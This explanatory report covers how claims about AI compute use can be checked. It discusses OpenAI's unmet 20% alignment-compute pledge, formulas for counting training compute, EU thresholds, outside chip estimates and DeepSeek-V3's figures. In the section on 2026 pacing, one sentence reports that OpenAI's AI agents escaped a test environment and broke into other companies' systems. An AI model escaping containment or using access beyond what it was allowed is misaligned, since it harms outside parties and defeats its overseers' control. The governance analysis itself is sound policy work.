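# Checking claims about AI compute use: third-party verification and government claim procedures

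## What is a compute-use claim, and why check it?

Building a modern AI system takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. A compute-use claim is a statement by a company or government about how much compute it used, where, or for what purpose, or that it never used compute for a forbidden purpose. Companies make these claims in announcements, regulatory filings and letters to legislators, and governments may one day make them to each other. The party that makes the claim is the prover, and the party that checks it, such as an auditor, a regulator or a foreign state, is the verifier.

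### Chips, operations and hours

AI computation runs on AI chips, processors that carry out many multiplications and additions at once. Most people call them GPUs because they developed from graphics processing units. Analysts often measure a mix of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Companies install thousands of chips in data centres and link them into clusters so that many can work on one job.

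Training produces a model by running data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the company. Much the same hardware does both, so a cluster that answers customers' questions this month can train a new model next month, and a verifier cannot tell from the number of chips whether they were used for training or inference.

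A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and is the usual unit for training compute. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running, or reserved, for one hour. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its compute in GPU-hours, workload by workload. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires an assumption about how many operations the chips performed per second. If each H100 chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its advertised peak for the arithmetic that training commonly uses, a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 21 million GPU-hours, or about six weeks on 20,000 chips. At half that rate, the same number of FLOP takes twice as many GPU-hours.

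### Four kinds of claim

"This model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train" is a claim about quantity. It concerns one past event, and the prover should have records of how many chips it used, for how long, and to run what program. Regulators care about such claims because some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold.

"A fifth of our compute goes to safety" is a claim about allocation, the division of a company's compute among its uses. To check it, a verifier has to know the company's total compute as well as the amount used for safety, and needs a rule for sorting work into categories. Dean and Larsen give a hypothetical disclosure in which research that makes AI more capable takes about two-thirds of a company's compute. Moving a few large projects between that category and a neighbouring one would change the figure, even if the chips were used in the same way.

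Claims about inventory or location take the form "these are all our chips, and they are here". A verifier can visit the building and count the chips there, but it is harder to confirm that the claimant has no chips in any other building.

A claim of absence, such as "we ran no training above the limit", is the hardest to prove because no record can show it directly. The prover can produce logs of a thousand permitted jobs without ruling out a forbidden one. To rule it out, the verifier needs a complete list of the chips and a complete account of what they did, so a claim of absence includes an inventory claim. Even a small gap can leave the claim unproven. If a company with 100,000 H100s accounts for 95% of a year's chip time, the missing 5% is about 44 million GPU-hours. At the rate above, that would cover a run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the size of the example. The gap may well be idle machines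 and sloppy logging, but the verifier can't tell.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) makes the same point about rules that don't mention compute, such as a rule that a company must delay using a new model internally. Nearly any such rule fails if the company has compute that nobody effectively monitors, because the company can do the prohibited work there.

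### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains an allocation claim about the future: OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning getting such systems to follow human intent. It gives no total, unit or yearly schedule, and it includes no arrangement for outsiders to check the claim. It is also a little unclear who would receive the compute, because the opening paragraph mentions the new team and the 20% together, while OpenAI later describes the team as its chief bet and expects many other teams to contribute.

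Ten months later, Sutskever and Leike had left and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported in Fortune that the team never received the promised compute. His sources were half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. They said the team used the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. They also said leadership routinely refused the team's requests for more compute between reassessments, although its total use never came near 20%. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

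One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%, which matters for any attempt to check it. The figure could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment of 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied on 31 July 2024 that it would continue to uphold the promise, which BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) gives as 20% of its computing resources for safety-related research over multiple years. The next day the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted his own version of the promise, which was at least 20% of the computing resources for "safety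 efforts across the entire company" (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024).

These are different promises. The 2023 wording covers 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by that July, which would be only 2% of its compute in 2027 if its fleet grew tenfold by then. Altman's wording has no such cutoff date. The purpose has also widened, from aligning superintelligence to safety in general. The 2023 announcement explicitly described the new team's work as additional to existing safety work on products like ChatGPT, so counting that existing work towards the 20% is hard to reconcile with the original promise.

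The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its pledge. There is good evidence that the team itself went short of compute, since Kahn's sources agree with one another and with Leike. But they were less well placed to know how much compute the rest of the company used for alignment. The pledge also ran for four years, until July 2027. If OpenAI could leave most of the compute until the end, nobody could have called the pledge broken in May 2024, though it would be odd for a company planning to catch up later to refuse compute to a team far below its share. To settle the question, an outsider would have needed the July 2023 compute total, a ledger of compute by project, an agreed rule for what counts as alignment work, and somebody with the access to compare them. OpenAI offered none of these with the pledge, which left reporters to question former staff and senators to write to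 the company.

### What a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Kahn's article as a case of a leading company falling short of a commitment to invest in safety, and lists such episodes among the reasons for wanting verification. Its description of the case somewhat overstates the evidence. The paper is a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and it draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It deals with agreements between states, but the four subgoals it sets out for verification are just as useful to a domestic regulator or an auditor.

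- *Declared uses are accurate.* A declared use is one that the prover has reported. The verifier establishes that the models and their outputs came about in the way the prover says, from that code and that data.
- *Declared uses are compliant.* The verifier establishes that the models, data and code have whatever properties the rules require, for instance that a model passed a test of how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.
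- *Declared clusters hide no large undeclared use.* The reported jobs have to add up to what the known data centres could have done in the period.
- *No undeclared clusters exist.* Nobody holds a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could do the forbidden work.

Checking a plain quantity claim requires only checking its accuracy. Checking OpenAI's pledge would also have required a sorting rule and a full account of the known clusters. Checking a claim of absence requires all of these, plus a search for undeclared clusters. The prover's records help least with that search, since a party that hides a data centre will not list it.

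Baker and colleagues limit the problem to large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months. At the rate assumed earlier, 5,000 H100s running for three months deliver about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit excludes university groups and small firms but still covers the biggest training runs. They also note that a prover that refuses to cooperate may never give the verifier direct evidence of a violation, but the rules can treat the refusal itself as a violation or let the verifier presume one, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

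Verifying compliance with a rule doesn't show that the rule is a good one. A verifier might establish beyond doubt that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, but according to Baker and colleagues, it would take a separate analysis to find out whether staying under that limit reduces the danger the rule was meant to address.

### Who wants the checks in 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One copy has 1,171 signatories. A day after publication, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then move faster than anyone can understand or control the results, and that every company and country is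 under pressure not to slow down alone. They say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Lifland defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given level of capability.

The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they want the option of slowing down but do not want a pause. Their statement does not mention compute or verification. Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing short of switching the chips off requires companies to be able to show how they are using their compute. He proposes regular, audited reports of compute allocation as the first step. He favours pacing and rates his confidence in the argument as medium.

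Competitors have the most immediate motive to check a compute-use claim. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, and Altman afterwards said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors that don't. Experts told Nolan that the companies therefore want neutral guidance with government backing, so that a slowdown could be verified and every company held to the same rules at the same time.

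Legislators and regulators need checks because a duty triggered by compute is worth little if the company's own figure is the only one. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to coordinate and described joint pacing as probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe. The senators who wrote to OpenAI described the public's interest as being able to trust a leading AI company's "fidelity to its public promises".

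Rival states would want the most demanding checks, because each fears that its own restraint will give the other an advantage. Baker and colleagues also see a commercial use for verification. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to more than a dozen countries, and the US government might replace some blanket bans with narrower rules if sellers could verify what exported chips were doing. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government to speed up work on verification so that "mutually distrustful parties" can make agreements. They are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they worry that a few companies could turn a regulatory apparatus to their own advantage. Baker and colleagues worry that verification without limits could expose trade secrets and concentrate information and power with whoever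 does the verifying.

### Claim procedures and government backing

A claim procedure is a fixed process in which a party files a claim with evidence, a named body reviews it, and the finding has a defined effect. The exchange between the senators and OpenAI had a question, a deadline and an answer, but nobody was responsible for checking the answer against records, and the answer had no defined effect.

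A company might have to show every six months that it did no training above a compute limit. It files a list of its chips and an account of how it used them. A reviewer inspects both and asks for more information if the reported hours don't add up. The company can keep operating if the finding is favourable, but otherwise it can't start its next large training run until it has explained the gap.

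People often say that such a process should be government-backed, which can mean three things. A public authority may accredit the checker, deciding who is competent and independent enough to do the work. It may compel the evidence, so that the company cannot withhold its logs or keep inspectors out. Or it may give the finding legal effect, such as a fine, a permit or a presumption in court. Lifland's proposal has outside auditors verifying the reports "ideally with government support", which could mean any of the three. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* uses even broader language, accepting that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the "rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms".

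An accredited auditor without a right to the evidence sees only what the company chooses to hand over. An agency that can demand the logs may have no staff who can read them. If the review was poor, a finding with legal force does more harm than an informal one, especially when the company cannot appeal.

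## How is training compute counted?

Every figure for training compute is an estimate. A developer can estimate it from the model, by calculating how many operations the training required, or from the hardware, by calculating how many operations the chips performed during training. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's AI Act presumes that the model matches the most advanced ones and gives its developer extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

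### Counting from the model

A dense model uses all of its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on every piece of input. For such a model the usual formula is

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice.

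The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

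The formula leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, but this usually makes little difference. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25.

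A mixture-of-experts model can cause a much larger error, because it sends each token through only some of its parameters. P should then be the number of active parameters, meaning those used on each token. If the invented model used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, its training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure for a dense model. A verifier who knows only the total parameter count can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten.

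### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula is

training compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. An H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10^14 FLOP) per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Suppose the developer trained the invented model on 16,000 H100s for 70 days, or about 6.05 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Multiplying the four quantities gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

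A chip's peak speed is usually twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The annex on counting in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treats all operations equally, whatever their number format. The same chips running for the same 70 days at 40% utilisation would therefore come to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 8-bit.

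Utilisation is the hardest quantity to check from outside. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. In the example, a verifier who knew the chips, the days and the format, but not the utilisation, could only estimate that the run used between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the gap means for a checker

The two counts for the invented model differ by about 6%, which does not suggest a false report. A utilisation of 37.6% instead of 40% would remove the difference. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with published details, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

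But a normal percentage gap can still be a lot of compute. The 6% in the example is about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. If the hardware count were 1.4 times the model count, the unexplained part would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Comparing the two counts can expose a wildly wrong figure, but it can't show that the chips were used for nothing else.

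Close agreement between the two counts may also be weak evidence that either is right. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations the model needs per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. A developer that puts this figure into the hardware formula gets 6 × P × D back, whatever P and D it started with. The hardware count is therefore a check only if someone measures utilisation on the chips, or if the verifier has independent evidence of the chips and the hours.

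Erben and colleagues accept that comparing estimates would not catch a developer that falsifies its data, because the developer supplies the data for both estimates. They would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, which is far too loose a test for a model close to a threshold. The Commission is stricter about the estimate itself and allows a margin of 30%. Even so, a developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP and stay within the margin with a true total of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

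### The Joint Research Centre framework

Erben and colleagues wrote their framework to help the Commission apply the AI Act, but it is their own opinion, not the position of the Commission or the Joint Research Centre. They want the total to indicate how capable a model is, so they start from the computation that shaped the model. Computation counts only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

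Their example of dependent inputs is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the compute. The search counts because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that version of AlphaGo Zero.

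The developer then reports both a model-based and a hardware-based estimate, and the regulator averages them. The main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product, but the practical guidance annex uses the harmonic mean, which is always a little lower. This looks like a slip and would rarely matter. But for a model with estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, so the model crosses the threshold only if the regulator uses the geometric mean.

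Erben and colleagues also let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that errors of this size hardly matter because thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten. That is reasonable for a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP but less so near the 10^25 threshold, where a developer could track 9 × 10^24 FLOP and leave another 2 × 10^24 untracked.

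They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and reviewing it twice a year. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold over time, because they let developers get the same capability from less compute. Society's growing resilience and the regulator's limited staff are reasons to raise it. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, as they did between 2018 and 2024, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to double every six months.

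The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, so the framework has to define when a developer knows this. Three to twelve months before training, the developer knows the most compute it could use. One to three months before, it has a rough size for the model and the dataset. Small trial runs two to six weeks before training make the estimate more reliable, and in the last few days to two weeks the developer fixes the design and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues treat the developer as knowing once it commits the chips. A developer that does so only a few days before training and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission would notify it after training had begun. The rule also fits poorly when a developer keeps training one model indefinitely, so they suggest that the two weeks should then start when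 the developer commits to a training schedule that it expects to cross the threshold.

To verify the count, they would require the developer to hand over the inputs to both formulas, and they suggest basing a third estimate on energy use. A regulator could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, question cloud providers and protect whistleblowers. High performance by itself is weak evidence of underreporting, since the developer may have found a better method.

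### Seven principles for a wider count

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles. They worry more about developers choosing the definition that gives the lowest total than about matching the total to one model's capability.

- *Count everything the developer spends on the project.* A narrow count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt.
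- *Leave out open resources that others released for free.* A developer often can't find out how much compute went into a dataset it downloaded, and its competitors can download the same one.
- *Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.* Otherwise a developer near a threshold has a reason to cut its safety testing.
- *Accept reasonable estimates.* A developer that pays to query another company's model can't see how much compute the answers took.
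- *Require itemised reports.* An auditor can then examine every estimate and exemption, with the developer's reasons for it.
- *Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.* Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while human-written data is expensive and takes none, so a developer can lower one total by raising the other.
- *Update the thresholds and standards regularly.* Training methods change quickly, and Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three or six months.

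The principles conflict with the Joint Research Centre framework over whether to count abandoned branches of development and safety training. Erben and colleagues build on guidance from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and that guidance leaves out abandoned branches. Casper and colleagues say that exemptions of this kind would let developers omit large parts of their work. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it often also makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues accept that safety and capability work are hard to separate, but would allow the exemption if the developer can justify it to an auditor.

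Counting all the compute used in a project is harder to game, but somebody has to decide where the project begins and ends. Casper and colleagues concede that a company never does its research in complete isolation, so some basic research will belong to several models or to none in particular. A narrow count has fewer of these boundary problems, but a regulator learns less from it about how much compute the developer used.

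### Which work enters the total?

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate data that any model could learn from, although they note that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation as something to count. The Commission counts this compute unless the data is publicly accessible, and it includes the compute used for discarded samples, which can make up most of the total. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter. If a 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 1 trillion, generating them all takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, of which 8 × 10^23 is for the tokens kept.

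In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues also leave it out, but they count the compute the teacher uses during the student's training. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs below $6 million for its V3 model but did not include the cost of R1, a model V3 had learned from. However, if ten students learn from one teacher, their approach counts the teacher's training compute in all ten totals.

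In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) argue that thresholds miss several techniques that give a developer more capability for the same training compute. They estimate that using an existing model as a teacher for a new one, the student, can reduce the compute needed by up to tenfold. They propose either dividing the threshold by ten for students or regulating every student whose teacher was above it. The tenfold figure looks high. Much of their evidence compares a student's size with its teacher's, which doesn't show how much compute an equally capable model would have needed without a teacher. Their chart does make that comparison, and in it the best students needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

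Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected dataset. The Commission adds it to the total, and Erben and colleagues' framework counts it because it updates the final model. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about a US executive order that is no longer in force, would count it only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They base this threshold on published scaling data, in which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%, about the smallest change that can be distinguished from random variation. The threshold sensibly spares the many small developers who adapt open models, but Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods improve a model considerably with 1% of the original compute or less.

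According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission treats a developer that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Every attempt takes compute, even if most contribute nothing to training. Suppose a model generates ten answers of equal length and trains on the best one. Per parameter and per token of that answer, generating all ten takes 10 × 2 = 20 operations and training takes 6. If D includes only the chosen answer, the usual formula counts 6 of these 26 operations. The hardware count includes all 26 if the developer's records cover the chips that generated the answers. Under Erben and colleagues' test, generating the answers counts as training compute because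 the answers depend on the model's current state. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for training after the initial phase, a much larger share than had been usual.

The way reused models are counted can change a total by a factor of ten. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP. They admit that developers might exploit this and that regulators might then have to add the models up. The European Commission already includes the training compute of the models that a developer combines, which on a plain reading gives 10^26 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would leave out an open model from another developer but suggest counting one that the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

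A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and training it further. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved between 20% and 76% of the compute. They propose a lower threshold for enlarged models, which in the EU would be 5 × 10^24 or even 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the experiments used small models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings for models near a threshold are uncertain.

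Sources differ on whether to count failed runs. The Commission leaves out experiments whose only contribution is what people learned from them, and Erben and colleagues leave out abandoned branches for much the same reason. Casper and colleagues count both. If a developer trains five versions and releases the best, a narrow count includes only that one.

None of these rules counts inference compute used after release, although a model often gives better answers when it uses more compute per request. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace about 100 times the training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into equivalent training compute and add it to the total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as 10^26. This would be hard to administer because the amount of extra compute can differ with every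 customer and isn't fixed when training ends. They also note that heavy inference makes each request more expensive, which limits how much developers will rely on it.

### One project, three honest totals

An invented project shows how much the compute total depends on these definitions. The developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run, 0.8 × 10^24 for fine-tuning, 1.5 × 10^24 to write reusable synthetic data that it kept private, 6 × 10^24 to train a teacher model and 3 × 10^24 on runs it abandoned. The table shows the count under each of the three sets of rules, in units of 10^24 FLOP, without the 20% allowance for small items.

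| Work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Private synthetic data | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Abandoned runs | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 8.8 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

Counting the synthetic data alone is enough to raise the model's total from 8.8 to 10.3, above the EU threshold of 10 in these units. A developer could report either figure without saying anything false about its chips, its data or its runs. A regulator that received only the 8.8 figure would have trouble noticing the omission, because the 17% difference is well within the 30% margin for estimates. An itemised report of the kind Casper and colleagues propose would list the synthetic data separately, so the regulator could apply its own rule to it.

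## What can outsiders learn from public records, chip counts and cloud providers?

A regulator can use evidence from other parties as well as the developer's own report. Chip makers tell investors how much they sell, cloud companies keep bills, electricity companies know how much power they supply to a site, and anyone can buy satellite pictures of a building under construction. An outsider can use these records to estimate how many chips a company has, but it is much harder to find out what the company used them for.

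### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the research institute estimates the compute available to five leading developers. Its estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its compute drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 0.6 a year later, and it put the figure for the end of 2025 at about 1.9 gigawatts.

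Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that these gigawatts cover only the computing equipment. Otherwise they also include cooling and other building loads, and the equipment drew less. Epoch AI also needs to know the mix of chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips added each year match the mix Nvidia sold six weeks to six months earlier. An H100 accounts for about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and surrounding equipment, while a newer GB200 accounts for about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

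As a check, it also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion, by the rental price of a chip, which gave 1.64 million chips. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The close match for 2025 is encouraging because the power and spending figures are separate records, though both probably came from OpenAI.

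The table gives the estimates for all five developers at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Main evidence | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures, Nvidia's sales | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, with a rough guess at DeepMind's share | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | A competitor's estimate of its power | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
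| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, with a rough guess at the lab's share | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | Company statements and filings, satellite images | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were in two large campuses near Memphis, which its parent company SpaceX describes in its filings. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because each lab's share of its parent company's chips is uncertain. Even a good count of a company's chips therefore does little to check a claim about how it allocates them. Epoch AI has a fair idea of how many chips Google owns, and Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business, but outsiders don't know how the rest is divided between DeepMind and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of all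 Google's working AI chips anywhere from 32% to 67%, and it calls its estimate of the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy".

The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI, as a competitor, may be biased. By the memo's figure, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud spending was only 42% of OpenAI's, possibly because Anthropic grew late in the year or pays less per chip. Epoch AI also estimated that an Amazon campus in Indiana that mainly serves Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's own chips, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. That makes a total above a million plausible, but it isn't enough to determine whether the total is 0.9 or 1.5 million.

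Some of the uncertainty is about what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers, and including that compute can change the estimate by 10% to 25%. Epoch AI also counts the chips available to a developer without estimating how much they are used.

The OpenAI interval is 940,000 H100-equivalents wide. At the rate assumed earlier, a tenth of that many running for three months would deliver about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the EU threshold. Estimates of this kind could expose a company that declared only half its chips, but they are far too coarse to support a claim that no forbidden run took place.

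Outside estimates do help quantify OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which didn't include a total. If OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year, the pledged 20% was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. The total could be larger if "secured" included compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Epoch AI also reports that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development, but its sources don't show how much of that half went to safety research.

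### DeepSeek-V3 as a test case

DeepSeek published unusually full figures when it released its model V3 in December 2024, so V3 is a good test of what an outsider can check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek reports that pre-training, the long first phase of training, processed 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that does arithmetic at the same speed but has slower links between chips.

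The model formula gives the work that pre-training required:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware formula gives what the chips could have done at their full 16-bit speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second:

(2.66 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the first by the second gives a utilisation of about 35%, within the usual range of 20% to 60%. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation is about 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak.

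The low number of hours surprised people. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) contrasts V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance that took 30.84 million hours on H100s, between 11 and 12 times as many as V3's pre-training. But by the model formula, Llama's training also took between 11 and 12 times as many operations, so both companies got about 35% of the 16-bit peak from their chips. V3 needed far fewer hours mainly because it used 37 billion parameters on each token, while Llama used 405 billion. DeepSeek's figures require a clever model design but no unusual performance from the chips.

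This shows only that the claim is consistent, not that it is true. DeepSeek published the model's weights, so anyone can confirm the number of active parameters, but outsiders have only DeepSeek's word for the number of tokens and hours. If pre-training had really taken twice as many hours, utilisation would have been about 17% of the 16-bit peak, and a developer could have reported half the hours and still passed this check easily. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) gives 2,048 chips running for 55 days, or 2.70 million hours. This is also consistent with the claim, but it most likely derives from DeepSeek's figures and so isn't independent evidence.

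The dispute over V3's cost is partly due to confusion about what the figure covers. Training V3, including the phases after pre-training, took 2.788 million H800 hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers only the final training of one model, not earlier research, trial runs or the training of V3's teacher, R1. It also isn't what DeepSeek paid for its chips or staff, so comparing it with another company's whole budget is unfair.

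The dispute over hardware is about whether DeepSeek had chips it should not have had. The US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a report that DeepSeek had developed its model with Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That conclusion, as Asianet Newsable words it, is compatible with DeepSeek's account, because the United States allowed exports of the H800 until October 2023 and a chip DeepSeek bought legally before then is restricted now. Even if DeepSeek also had smuggled chips, its account of this one run could still be correct. Checking the 2.66 million hours would require the run's logs and a list of every chip the company could use.

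### What cloud companies can attest

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so the cloud companies they rent from have records of what they used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use cloud companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Cloud companies would secure the models on their machines, keep records of large customers, verify some of those customers' claims and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

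To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know what type of chip the customer reserved, how many, and for how long. This gives three of the four quantities in the hardware formula, since the type of chip determines the peak speed. Many providers also record network traffic, power use and how busy the chips are, because they need this data to maintain the equipment. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider could probably use such data to estimate a job's total compute and to tell large-scale training from inference, without looking at the customer's code. This is a judgement of feasibility, and they say that methods of classifying jobs still have to become robust against evasion.

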